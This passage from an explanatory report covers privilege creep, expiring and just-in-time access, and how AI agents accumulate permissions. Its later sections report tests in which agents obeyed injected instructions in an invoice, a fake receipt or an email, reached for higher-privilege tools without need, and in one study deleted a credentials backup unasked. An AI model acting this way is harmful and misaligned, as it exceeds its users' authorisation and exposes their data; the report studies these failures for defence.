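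The evidence for AI assistance is better for a related task, managing conditional access policies, which set the conditions under which people may sign in. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports an experiment with 162 identity administrators. Those with an AI agent were 48% more accurate, and needed 43% less time for the same accuracy. But the participants were specialists doing technical work such as merging policies and finding gaps in them. A line manager deciding whether a colleague still needs an access right faces a different problem, because the answer may depend on an informal arrangement that no system has recorded. No published trial seems to have tested AI recommendations in access reviews.

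Software could also check decisions after the review instead of recommending them beforehand, as Groll and his colleagues did. The reviewer then has no recommendation to copy, and a second person has to look at only a few suspicious approvals. In their test, the software flagged 33 approvals out of 34,744, few enough to check in an afternoon, and 30 of them deserved a second look. Flagging less suspicious approvals too would produce a longer list with more false alarms, but it would also give a company some idea of how many wrong approvals the short list had missed.

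## The case for access that expires by default

Even with smaller reviews, better information and checks on past approvals, an access right stays in place by default until someone decides to remove it. Some security engineers want to reverse this default, so that a right expires unless someone decides to keep it.

Supporters' best argument for expiry is that an employee who ignores a reminder to renew her access loses it, whereas access usually stays in place when a manager ignores a reminder to review it. Expiry also replaces excess rights, which nobody reports, with missing rights, which people report the same day. And it relies on the person who knows most about the work. A manager with 84 rights to check has to guess whether the clerk still enters suppliers, but the clerk knows. She has little reason to give up a right she no longer needs, but under expiry she only has to let it lapse.

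*The Data Enclave Advantage* takes this furthest by calling for "zero standing privilege", under which nobody holds access between tasks. An attacker who steals a login could then usually open little with it. The paper doesn't measure how much this helps.

With expiring access, a leftover right lasts an average of T(1/q − 1/2), where T is the length of each grant and q is the chance that the right lapses at its end date once the work is over. With 90-day grants, that average is 55 days if q is 90%, and 135 days if q is 50%. But if people renew out of habit and q is only 5.3%, it is about 4.6 years, the same as with quarterly reviews that revoke leftover rights at that rate. Expiry is therefore better than a review only if people let unneeded access lapse more often than reviewers revoke it.

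### Four ways to end access without a review

The simplest mechanism is an end date. Whoever approves the access sets the date, and the system stores it with the access right, which stops working after that date. Google Cloud's *Temporary elevated access* describes how an administrator can either give someone a group membership that expires or attach a time condition to the grant itself.

End dates depend on someone predicting when the work will end. The clerk's two managers could have done this easily, since they had agreed on six weeks. For an open-ended project, managers have a reason to guess long, because guessing too short brings complaints, and a date three years away is hardly better than none. An end date also covers only one grant, so if the clerk holds the same right through another grant, she keeps it.

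Just-in-time access makes people ask each time they need a right. AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* describes the basic sequence as a request for a specified period, a check that the need is legitimate, and a grant that ends on time. Razavi, in *Just-in-Time Access for AWS at Rippling*, explains how this works at a company that itself sells personnel and identity software:

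1. Each team writes its access rules in a file. A rule names the groups that may ask, the permissions they may ask for, the longest time allowed and the people who can approve.
2. An engineer makes a request in the chat program Slack. The software looks up her groups and shows her only the rules that apply to them.
3. Once an approver agrees, the software assigns the permission and schedules its removal.
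4. When the time is up, a scheduled job removes the permission. Another job has a language model summarize what she did, according to the logs, and compare it with the reason she gave.

Access can last past its expiry time. Li's *Access Service* describes a similar tool at Segment, a customer data company, where the job that removes expired access runs once a day. A more serious weakness is that engineers remain eligible to request a permission after it expires. If the clerk's company let former payments staff request the right to approve payments, she could keep getting it for years. Privilege creep would then build up in the list of permissions people may request.

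Rippling limits this problem with the third mechanism, which computes access from current job attributes. An administrator writes a rule such as "members of the payments team may approve payments", and the software reads each person's team, department and level from the personnel record. When the record changes, the software recalculates the person's groups and removes them from any that no longer fit, so nobody has to remember that the clerk once worked in payments.

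Some evidence suggests that attribute-based rules can be more precise than roles. In *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (2019), Sanders and Yue had software write such rules from activity logs. Using 4.7 million log events from Amazon's cloud, they found that the rules could produce fewer excess rights and fewer missing ones than a role-based approach.

But attribute rules are only as reliable as the personnel record. If the human resources department enters the clerk's move three months late, she keeps her old access until then. If it enters the move on time, she loses her supplier rights before the handover is over. Errors in the records are also hard to trace. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) describes software that flags suspicious permissions, but an analyst still has to work out whether the permission is wrong, the person's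 attributes are wrong or missing, or the software raised a false alarm.

In the fourth mechanism, software records each use of a right and removes the right after a set period without use. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* describes a technique that rewrites a cloud policy so that it comes closer to allowing only the access that logs show was used over a period such as 90 days. Segment's gentler version postpones the expiry date each time someone uses the role, so people don't have to keep requesting access for their daily work.

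As the clerk's log showed, this method can remove the right she needs at the end of the year and leave the one she uses for favors. Losing the right she needs matters less if she can get it back quickly. If that takes ten minutes, the company loses ten minutes a year. A right to restore systems after a disaster may be harder to get back, because the request tool may be down at the same time. The right she uses for favors won't expire on its own, since every favor extends it. For its more sensitive roles, Segment doesn't let use extend access, so people have to get approval again however often they use them.

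Here is what each mechanism would have done with the clerk's three supplier rights after her first move, when she was to help her old team for six weeks:

| Mechanism | What triggers removal | Data it relies on | Result for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | The date passes | A manager's estimate | She loses the rights after six weeks |
| Just-in-time access | The requested period ends | Eligibility rules and her stated reason | She holds the rights only while she is helping, as long as her new team may request them |
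| Job attributes | Her personnel record changes | The record and the rule | She loses the rights on the day she moves, too early |
| Disuse for 90 days | 90 days pass without use | The activity log | She keeps each right as long as she uses it occasionally |

All four will sometimes remove access that people need. In *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, Sanders and Yue (2018) argue that access policies are always imperfect and have to balance the risk of excess rights against the effort of correcting missing ones. Expiry reduces excess rights but leaves more rights missing, which is a good trade where missing rights can be restored quickly.

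### Whether automation makes reviews unnecessary

In the 2018 ISACA article, Vincent Schira, who manages security compliance at Domino's, argues that reviews add the most value where people grant and remove access by hand, and the least where software does it. He reasons that software that acts on every departure and job change is in effect checking access all the time, so a review may not be worth doing.

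He suggests basing the frequency of reviews on their results, such as the share of rights removed. If five users hold five rights each and a review removes two of the 25, that share is 8%. A company that usually sees few or minor removals could hold fewer reviews, while one that sees many unexplained removals should hold more and look for a fault in how it grants or removes access. He also recommends tracking the share of users who lose at least one right. If many users lose one right each, the company is probably giving that right to too many people. If a few users lose all their rights, the company is probably failing to close the accounts of people who have left.

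A low removal rate, like the European company's 1.2%, could mean either very good controls or tired reviewers, as Schira admits. So a company would need to check a sample of approvals before using the rate to cut back on reviews.

Automated rules also go out of date. Before Segment built its tool, an engineering manager there wrote scripts that assigned access by role and team. Li reports that the scripts failed when the company renamed, merged or split teams, or when someone switched teams. Nandan (2025), in *Redefining Privileged Access Management*, describes a just-in-time project covering more than 30,000 servers and 10,000 users. The software used an inventory database to assign servers to access rules, but the database didn't clearly show who owned each server, and its record of how systems were related was out of date. This made early attempts at automation unreliable, and Nandan wishes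 the team had cleaned up the database first.

Schira's argument holds for manual errors, such as forgotten removals. He also says that companies must keep the access system's data current and control changes to its settings, but he plays down how much this matters. An administrator who forgets to remove a right leaves one person with excess access, while an outdated rule can do the same to a whole team. Automation also misses any access granted outside the rules.

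### Delays, repeated requests and emergencies

Expiry creates work for the people who need access. At the financial company with about 500 permission assignments per user, 90-day expiry would require each employee to make about 2,000 renewals a year, or eight per working day. Companies therefore limit expiry to a few powerful roles, or spare people most of the requests by basing access on whether they use it and on their job attributes. Rippling's tool handles more than 500 requests a month from 80 teams, or about six per team.

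Someone also has to answer the requests. Before Ramp, a financial technology company, adopted just-in-time access, a backend engineer who requested access had to wait while an infrastructure engineer did a repetitive task, according to Ramp's engineering blog. Under Segment's old system, all requests went to one busy manager, who often knew little about the person asking. Just-in-time access would make these delays worse if it only increased the number of requests. Segment avoided this by having people who work closely with each system approve requests for it.

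Many companies speed up approvals by automating them. IBM's *What is just-in-time access?* describes systems that approve routine requests by rule and send sensitive ones to a person. The grocery delivery company Instacart lets an AI tool approve requests for low-risk roles, according to *Inside Instacart's Just-in-Time Access Playbook*, a page from ConductorOne, which sells the access software Instacart uses. The page also advises companies to automatically approve requests for a role that a team keeps asking for.

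An automatic approval still has an end date, so it doesn't bring back standing access, but it weakens the protection against stolen logins. If the software approves anything an eligible employee requests, an attacker with that employee's login may be able to request it too. The only remaining protections are the time limit and the record of the request. Human approvers can also fall into the habit of saying yes, as reviewers do, but they at least see one request with a stated reason instead of a list of 84 rights.

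Emergencies are the hardest case. If a payment system fails at three in the morning, an engineer may need powerful access before any approver wakes up. Companies have traditionally kept a few "break-glass" accounts with standing access for this. *The Data Enclave Advantage* objects that attackers can use these accounts too. It proposes emergency accounts with no standing permissions, which can be activated briefly after several people approve. IBM instead describes granting access at once, with heavy logging, a short time limit and an immediate alert, so that the emergency route doesn't become a permanent back door. Requiring several approvals gives better protection against attackers but delays the response to a failure. Segment has separate approval requirements for emergencies so that its tool doesn't block an engineer at night.

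### How employees get around access controls

People who can't get access through the official process often find another way. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, studied this through interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. The interviews were about the company's security policy and how it affected people's work. Even so, 75 of the 118 brought up problems with access. Bartsch (2012), in *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational*, counts how often each problem came up:

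| Problem | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Ways around the controls | 58 |
| Missing access because of restrictive rules | 40 |
| Decisions made without considering the consequences | 17 |
| More access than the work requires | 16 |
| Effort of requesting a change | 15 |
| Waiting for a change to take effect | 14 |
| Unclear or ineffective procedures | 13 |

Of the 58 mentions of ways around the controls, 25 involved other people, and 21 of those were password sharing. Another 20 involved technical means outside the system, such as emailing a document to someone who couldn't open the folder, and 13 involved tricks within the system, such as switching between accounts. One interviewee said that people used a colleague's account because getting access could take months. Even so, the employees described a high level of compliance with security rules and felt uneasy about breaking them.

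These counts show what kinds of problems occurred, but not how common they are. They count mentions rather than people, and Bartsch warns that employees may have selected themselves into the sample. Many of the complaints about missing access concerned blocked websites, which have little to do with job changes. But *Mismorphism* (Smith, Koppel and colleagues, 2015) also reports that when researchers talk to users, they find circumvention is endemic in fields from healthcare to finance.

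The company's two file-sharing systems are the most useful comparison for anyone designing expiring access. To get into a shared folder, an employee filled in a form and needed approval from their line manager and from whoever decided on access to that folder. Interviewees mostly complained about the procedure. For a SharePoint site, the employee clicked a link that emailed a request to someone in the team or department that ran the site. This was less formal, but the people deciding often had no training or clear authority, and the main problems were overly generous access and employees bypassing the system. A related paper, *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012), says that people who decide on access are "put on the spot" and lean toward business or security interests depending on their circumstances.

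Segment and Rippling also leave approvals to people close to the work, so their approvers could start approving requests too readily in the same way. That would make the time limit more important, because it ends access even when the approver should not have granted it.

The study didn't test expiring access, but it suggests that if a company let rights expire every 90 days and took two weeks to restore them, some employees might borrow a colleague's password. That password would keep working after the borrower's own access ended. The company's records would show less excess access, but its logs would attribute some actions to the wrong person.

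### What companies report after the change

The best measured result comes from Segment. Before the change, Li and colleagues found that employees had not used 60% of their privileged access in the previous 30 days. Afterwards, the number of people with privileged access fell by 90%, and no one had standing access to privileged cloud roles. Segment built the tool for itself and wasn't selling it, though companies also write such posts to impress customers and recruits.

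The 90% figure counts people who hold access at one moment, so it doesn't show that 90% of the people who had access never needed it. Suppose 20 engineers each need a role for one week, four times a year. With standing access, all 20 hold it all the time. With one-week grants, an average of 1.5 hold it (20 × 4/52), a fall of 92%, although all 20 still use it during the year. Similarly, more people at Segment had used the admin roles in the past 30 days than held them at the end of that period. Having fewer holders at any moment still makes an attacker who steals a random login much less likely to get privileged access.

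Instacart's experience comes closest to a direct comparison between expiry and reviews. It put expiry dates on all its access to Amazon's cloud, and people had to renew any access they wanted to keep. In a webinar quoted by ConductorOne, an Instacart engineer says that access was "cut in half" and that people had been approving it every quarter without needing it. If so, expiry removed in one cycle what several reviews had missed. Some people may have let access lapse because they could easily request it again, so probably less than half of it was unneeded. The page gives no counts, and ConductorOne, which published it, profits from the conclusion.

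ConductorOne's other figures are weaker evidence about security. The count of nearly 70,000 automated tasks shows that Instacart uses the software a lot. In a press release, ConductorOne quotes Instacart's claim that its AI tool was testing at "nearly 100% accuracy", but Instacart doesn't explain in the quoted passage what counted as a correct answer.

Neither Nandan, who calls his project very successful, nor Razavi gives before-and-after figures. ramimac.me's *Just-in-Time Cloud Access* (2023), a list its author has since updated, links to accounts from 22 companies. It dates Li's post to 2021. Temporary access is clearly practical for engineers at technology companies, but companies whose projects failed are less likely to write about them. There is much less evidence about office staff like the clerk. Instacart did extend expiring access to customer support, accounting and finance staff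 who use the payment service Stripe. They were skeptical at first but, according to ConductorOne, accepted it once they saw that approvals were often immediate.

None of these companies reports how often people lost access they needed, how long they waited to get it back, or whether password sharing increased. Without those figures, nobody can say whether the gain in security outweighed these problems.

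### What is left for a periodic review

At Instacart, records of each access request replaced quarterly reviews. The approver of a request knows what the access is for and that someone wants it now, which a quarterly reviewer often doesn't. But people at Instacart still certify the access policies once a year and check what the AI tool approved. Some of Instacart's auditors were cautious about the change. Companies that handle payment cards have less freedom, because PCI DSS still calls for a review of all user accounts every six months.

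A review is still the best way to check the assumptions behind expiry. Reviewers need to confirm who may request each right, who may approve it, which requests the software approves automatically, and whether the rules still match the company's teams. They also need to check emergency accounts, grants made outside the rules, and rights that haven't expired because someone keeps using them, since the log can't show whether the clerk should still be creating suppliers. ISACA suggests reviewing access when a role changes and reviewing only the rest on a fixed schedule, which would spread out this work.

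Reviewing rules is also easier than reviewing people's rights one by one. The payments manager may not know what the clerk did last quarter, but he can say whether anyone in reporting should be able to request the right to approve payments. If he says no, one change to the rule stops the whole reporting team from requesting it, including the analyst who joined with a copy of the clerk's access.

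## How AI agents accumulate permissions across tasks

The analyst started with the clerk's leftover access because a manager asked for a copy of it. An AI agent can get the same access without anyone requesting it, because an agent the clerk starts under her own login can usually do whatever she can.

Suppose she asks the agent for a spending report. The agent needs only the rights to view supplier records, view invoices and run spending reports, but within seconds it receives all nine rights that she collected over two job changes. Six of these are unnecessary for the agent's task, while five are unnecessary for her job, which involves more than this report.

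The leftover rights may also be more dangerous when the agent can use them. The clerk knows that suppliers' bank details are no longer her business, but the agent may not have been told, and it reads text written by outsiders. An invoice could contain a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. If the agent followed it, the purchasing system would record the change under the clerk's name.

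### Where an agent's permissions come from

In a 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells access control software, IT leaders reported using a person's existing permissions to limit what an AI agent could reach (Help Net Security, *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*). The agent then can't do more than its user, but it may inherit privileges the user has kept from years of earlier work.

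An agent that divides a task among subagents can also pass its access on to them. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to check a reported boundary change against satellite images, survey data and legal documents. An ordinary model gave the subagent for legal work the whole documents folder and three tools for reading and searching it. A model trained to grant less access gave it one PDF file and one tool. The trained model still completed all five rounds of the task, while the ordinary one completed four, though this is a single example.

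When a company gives an agent its own account, the agent usually has too much access from the first day. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give agents a fixed set of credentials at setup, covering every tool their role might need. This resembles a role template for new employees. Strictly speaking, this initial excess is not privilege creep, although creep can add to it.

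An agent also gains permissions when someone connects it to another service. Many services use OAuth for this, so the agent doesn't need the user's password. The user approves one or more scopes, each of which allows a bundle of operations, or methods, such as reading or deleting an email. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, compared the scopes that the ChatGPT and Claude assistants requested for several services with the smallest scopes sufficient for the tools they offered. Six connections requested too much:

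| Connection | Methods the requested scopes allow | Methods the smallest sufficient scopes allow |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connections requested permission to change and delete emails and events, although the assistant's advertised functions only read them. Three other connections requested no more than they needed. The companies may have changed these settings since December 2025. The right-hand column can also overstate what a tool needs, because the service may not offer a narrow enough permission scope.

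Once a user connects a tool to an agent, it tends to stay available. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. Agent providers recommend switching tools on only when needed, which leaves users to switch them off again. Users can also install skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work. *SkillScope* (2026) found excess privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 skills in circulation, or just under 10%.

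Approvals from earlier tasks are the closest equivalent to an employee's leftover rights. In MiniScope, a permission system that Zhu and colleagues built, a user can allow a request once, for the current session, or always. Session permissions end with the session, but "Always allow" applies to every later session until the user finds the setting and changes it, even if the user chose it to finish one task faster.

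### Twenty tasks with nothing taken away

Suppose an agent needs three new permissions for each of 20 tasks and loses none. After *n* tasks it holds 3*n* permissions, of which 3(*n* − 1) are excess.

| Task | Permissions held | Permissions needed | Excess | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 80% |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 90% |
| 20 | 60 | 3 | 57 | 95% |

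Real tasks overlap more than this. If every task after the first reuses two old permissions and adds one, the agent ends with 22 permissions, of which 19 (86%) are excess. The share is still high because each task needs only a few of the permissions the agent has accumulated. An employee's job changes every few years, whereas an agent might finish 20 tasks in a day, so a quarterly review could come long after most of the excess had built up.

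An agent stops accumulating permissions once it has all the available ones, which can happen quickly. Gmail had only ten scopes in Zhu and colleagues' data. They simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent from several types of user. The user who always chose "Always allow" had to confirm only the first few requests, because after that the agent had every permission it asked for. The most cautious user always chose "Allow once", so the agent accumulated no permissions and the user had to confirm far more requests, up to about 60% of them. A language model generated the requests, so these results illustrate how the options work but don't measure how people use them.

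An agent accumulates permissions only if something persists after a task ends, such as a permanent approval, a connection nobody removed, or an account whose rights someone keeps extending. An agent that starts each task in a new session with the same fixed credentials has the same excess permissions on its twentieth task as on its first.

### What companies report about agents' access

Delinea's survey suggests that such leftovers are common. Help Net Security reports that 42% of IT and security leaders said their organizations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organizations revoked permissions on a schedule, some left credentials active until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools. Yet 99.7% of respondents said they had a formal policy on what data AI tools could access. As at the Homeland Security agencies, having a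 policy evidently does not ensure that access is removed.

The 42% is a share of organizations, so it doesn't show how many agents kept access, how much they kept or for how long. Organizations without automatic removal may still remove access by hand. Delinea also has an interest in the finding. Some organizations could revoke an agent's credentials at once but needed more time to end its session, and the agent might keep working until then. This problem rarely comes up with employees.

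Only 36% of IT respondents said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorized it. A reviewer deciding whether an agent still needs a permission would want to ask that person. 76% of employees said they had bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems, so the permissions those tools hold may not appear in any request record.

Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on another survey, which covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. It found that 70% now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. While 84% claimed to see how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes. Only about a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any control.

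An executive at the security company Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. The executive said companies therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". This is the opinion of someone whose company sells containment software, but it matches what access teams said about employees, whose old rights they also meant to remove later.

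### Measuring leftover permissions step by step

Neither survey measures how much leftover access an agent has. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to do so within a single task, which they treat as a fixed series of steps. They define a permission by its tool, operation, resource and scope, and compare three sets at each step:

- *P* contains the permissions the current step requires.
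- *F* contains the permissions that the current step or any later step requires.
- *A* contains the permissions the agent can reach just before the step, whether or not it uses them.

Capability-step exposure is the number of permissions in *A* but not in *P*, summed over all steps, so a permission that is available but unneeded for four steps counts four times. Stale-after-use exposure counts only permissions in *A* that an earlier step required and are no longer in *F*. Yu and colleagues treat this as the direct measure of privilege creep. Residual privilege debt is the number of permissions the agent can still reach after the last step.

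The definition of *A* matters because an agent may have more than one route to a permission. After someone revokes the original grant, the agent could still reach a system through a cached session or another program's credentials, much as the clerk could approve payments through her old direct grant. The simulation has no such extra routes, but auditors at a real company would have to look for them.

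Yu and colleagues compare three permission policies on a three-step task in which an agent reads an object (*r*), changes a configuration (*c*) and sends a message (*m*). Static Task Scope grants at the start every permission the task requires. Monotonic On-Demand grants each permission when a step first needs it and never revokes it. Step Lease grants only the permissions the current step needs and revokes them when the step ends.

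| | Static Task Scope | Monotonic On-Demand | Step Lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable at step 1, which needs *r* | *r*, *c*, *m* | *r* | *r* |
| Reachable at step 2, which needs *c* | *r*, *c*, *m* | *r*, *c* | *c* |
| Reachable at step 3, which needs *m* | *r*, *c*, *m* | *r*, *c*, *m* | *m* |
| Capability-step exposure | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| Stale-after-use exposure | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
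| Residual privilege debt | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Granting permissions later halves the total exposure, from 6 to 3, but leaves the stale exposure at 3 because the agent still keeps each permission after its last use. At step 2, both persistent policies still let the agent read the object, though it has finished reading. At step 3, both still let it read and configure.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, gives the common advice to start with minimal permissions and request more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). Unless something also takes permissions away, an agent that follows this advice keeps every permission it gets, as the agent does under Monotonic On-Demand.

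### The results of CreepScope

Yu and colleagues then applied the measures to 12 workflows, four each for storage, communication and cloud operations. They added a fourth policy, Full Access, which gives the agent every permission in the workflow's domain. The averages break down as follows:

| Policy | Total exposure | Before first use | After last use | Never required | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
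| Full Access | 117.33 | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 22.33 |
| Static Task Scope | 26 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Monotonic On-Demand | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Step Lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full Access has nine times the exposure of Monotonic On-Demand, but the same stale exposure. The difference comes entirely from permissions that were granted too early or never needed. A company that replaced Full Access with Static Task Scope could therefore report a 78% fall in exposure without reducing privilege creep.

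The numbers follow from the design of the workflows. Every workflow has four to seven steps, each step needs one permission, and no permission is needed twice. With *T* steps and no revocation, the stale exposure is 0 + 1 + ... + (*T* − 1), or *T*(*T* − 1)/2. Workflows of four, five, six and seven steps therefore have stale exposures of 6, 10, 15 and 21, with an average of 13. The exercise confirms that the software calculates the measures correctly, but it is not a finding about agents, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

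The formula shows why long tasks are a particular problem. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the stale exposure, because there are more leftover permissions and each stays available for longer. The same calculation works for the agent with 20 tasks if each task counts as one step with three permissions, which gives a stale exposure of 3 × (20 × 19 / 2), or 570. An attacker waiting for one particular permission therefore has many more chances to misuse it.

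A separate test used a real model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mail system. The agent had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In half of the 24 runs, a fake delivery receipt arrived after the approved reply had gone out, with an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The agent tried to do so in all 12 of these runs. The second message went out in all nine runs under the three policies that left the sending permission in place. Step Lease blocked it in all three of its runs, and the agent then archived the original. The agent completed the required steps in all 24 runs.

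The nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three runs of each policy produced the same sequence of actions despite using different random seeds. In effect, each policy was tested once. Once the agent tried to send the message, the policy also determined the outcome. The test does show that the receipt fooled this model and that the model could finish its work after a refusal. Many larger models might have ignored the receipt, while others might have kept trying to send the message after being refused.

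Step Lease also had perfect information. Yu and colleagues wrote the workflows by hand and told the software exactly which permissions each step required, so it never withheld one that was needed. They call this an upper bound, not something a company could deploy. The workflows have no retries, branches or permissions that the agent needs again later, which would make it harder to decide when to end a lease. Each run also covers only one workflow. All three persistent policies left permissions in place at the end of it, but no later task inherited them, so CreepScope measures creep within a task and not the accumulation across tasks that the 20-task example describes.

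### Working out which permissions a task needs

A working version of Step Lease would have to predict which permissions an agent needs. Researchers have tried to calculate them, ask a language model for them, or find them by experiment.

An agent using MiniScope first submits a plan listing the methods it intends to call. MiniScope then chooses the set of scopes that covers every call and has the smallest total size, where a scope's size is the number of methods it allows. Suppose a task needs methods X and Y. One scope allows X and four other methods, another allows Y and five others, and a broad scope allows all 11 of these plus method Z. The two narrow scopes have a total size of 5 + 6 = 11 and the broad one has a size of 12, so MiniScope requests the narrow ones.

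Suppose the next task needs Z, and the user has chosen "Always allow" for everything. MiniScope treats the existing scopes as fixed and looks for the smallest addition, so it requests the broad scope and keeps the others. If the third task needs only X, the agent can still use all 12 methods. The agent's access grows and never shrinks, even though each request is as small as possible at the time. The session limit prevents this, but users have to choose it.

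Zhu and colleagues also asked five language models to pick the smallest sufficient scopes for the same plans. The proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and the two open models 20% to 34%. The models did worst when a plan involved several services. Depending on the setting, their choices allowed on average 1.03 to 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's. A language model wrote the requests behind the plans, and a better model might do better on real requests.

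The number of methods is a crude measure of harm, because deleting every email counts the same as reading a setting. Zhu and colleagues say developers can substitute another measure, but *Incomparable Minima* points out that they don't discuss whether the lowest-scoring set is the only one. A task may be possible with either of two sets of permissions, neither of which contains the other. In that case, "least privilege" doesn't identify a single set, and somebody has to decide which would do less damage.

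Progent, another system, lets a language model write the rules and then limits what the model can change. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The model writes a first policy that allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack. The model proposes allowing the agent to read recent emails, look up a Slack name and post a message. This expands the agent's permissions, so it takes effect only after approval.
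3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing messages only to that name, and the software applies this at once because it narrows the permissions.
4. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox. Even if the model falls for it and proposes allowing outgoing email, that is an expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse.

Progent uses a conventional program, not the language model, to determine whether each policy change expands the agent's permissions. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with built-in attacks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent remained about as useful. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

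Progent starts each task with a new policy, so permissions don't carry over from one task to the next. Within a task, a permission can still outlast its use. When the agent in the example posts to Slack, its policy allows four actions, and it no longer needs three of them. An attacker could do little with these three because they are narrow. One, for example, allows only a search for a particular email from Alice. Progent blocks unapproved expansions of the policy, but it doesn't force the model to propose removing a permission as soon as the agent has finished using it.

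The weakest point in this approach is the model's judgment of what the task needs. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested that judgment in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* with AuthBench, a set of 120 computer tasks. For each task, a model had to decide which files the agent could read, change or run. Leading models often left out permissions the task required while granting sensitive ones it didn't. Making a model more cautious wouldn't solve this, because it would remove needed permissions along with unneeded ones.

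Giving the models more time to reason didn't help either, and mostly made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first simulate the task and list everything it might need, then question each entry. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

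Experiments can test more directly whether an agent needs a permission. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the instruction files that coding agents read, which an attacker could use to request excessive permissions. Its software removes one permission at a time and reruns the task. If the result still passes its tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task. *PRISM* (2026) similarly hides some of an agent's tools and measures how the chance of success changes.

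A company can check whether an agent needs a permission by removing it and repeating the task in a test environment, as often as the company is willing to pay for. It couldn't do this with an employee, because a manager would have to make a clerk repeat the same month without the permission. Agents should therefore be easier to manage than people in this respect. But if a task can use either of two permissions, removing each one separately makes both look unnecessary, even though removing both breaks the task. A permission that no test run needed may also be required in a rare situation that the tests didn't include.

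All these methods can withhold permissions that an agent needs, and a user who is repeatedly asked for them may choose "Always allow". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. It notes that the field has no agreed criteria for this yet.

### Agents that use more privilege than they need

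Excess permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use higher privileges than they need in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave an agent three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could do the job. The lower-privilege tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to privileges, such as a connection error, and the agent had up to five turns to try again or switch tools.

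Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while a lower-privilege one was available. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made these choices more common. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent with leftover permissions can use them when its usual route fails, instead of calling the help desk as an employee might.

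Training against harmful requests didn't reliably reduce the use of higher-privilege tools. One such method made Ministral much less willing to carry out harmful instructions, but its use of these tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and Qwen2.5's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because the request is harmless and the agent has permission to use the tool. Instructions to prefer lower privileges helped somewhat but lost much of their effect after failures. Training on the specific problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% of scenarios.

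Yang and colleagues used invented tools in a simulation, where failures do no real damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), however, describes what happened when four widely used coding agents were asked to tidy up a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish. Three of the four agents also deleted a backup file containing credentials. Nobody had attacked them or told them to touch that file. They had permission to delete files on the machine, and the request didn't spell out which ones to leave.

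Some software removes excess access by ending permissions that go unused for 90 days. This works only if use is a sign of need. If an agent switches to a powerful tool whenever a weaker one fails, regular use will keep the permission for the powerful tool from expiring, even if the agent doesn't need it.

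## Whether agents should be governed like employees

If regular use doesn't prove that an agent needs a permission, someone has to judge the need in another way. Managers do this for employees at job changes and access reviews. People who write about agents disagree on whether this would work for software.

### Three views

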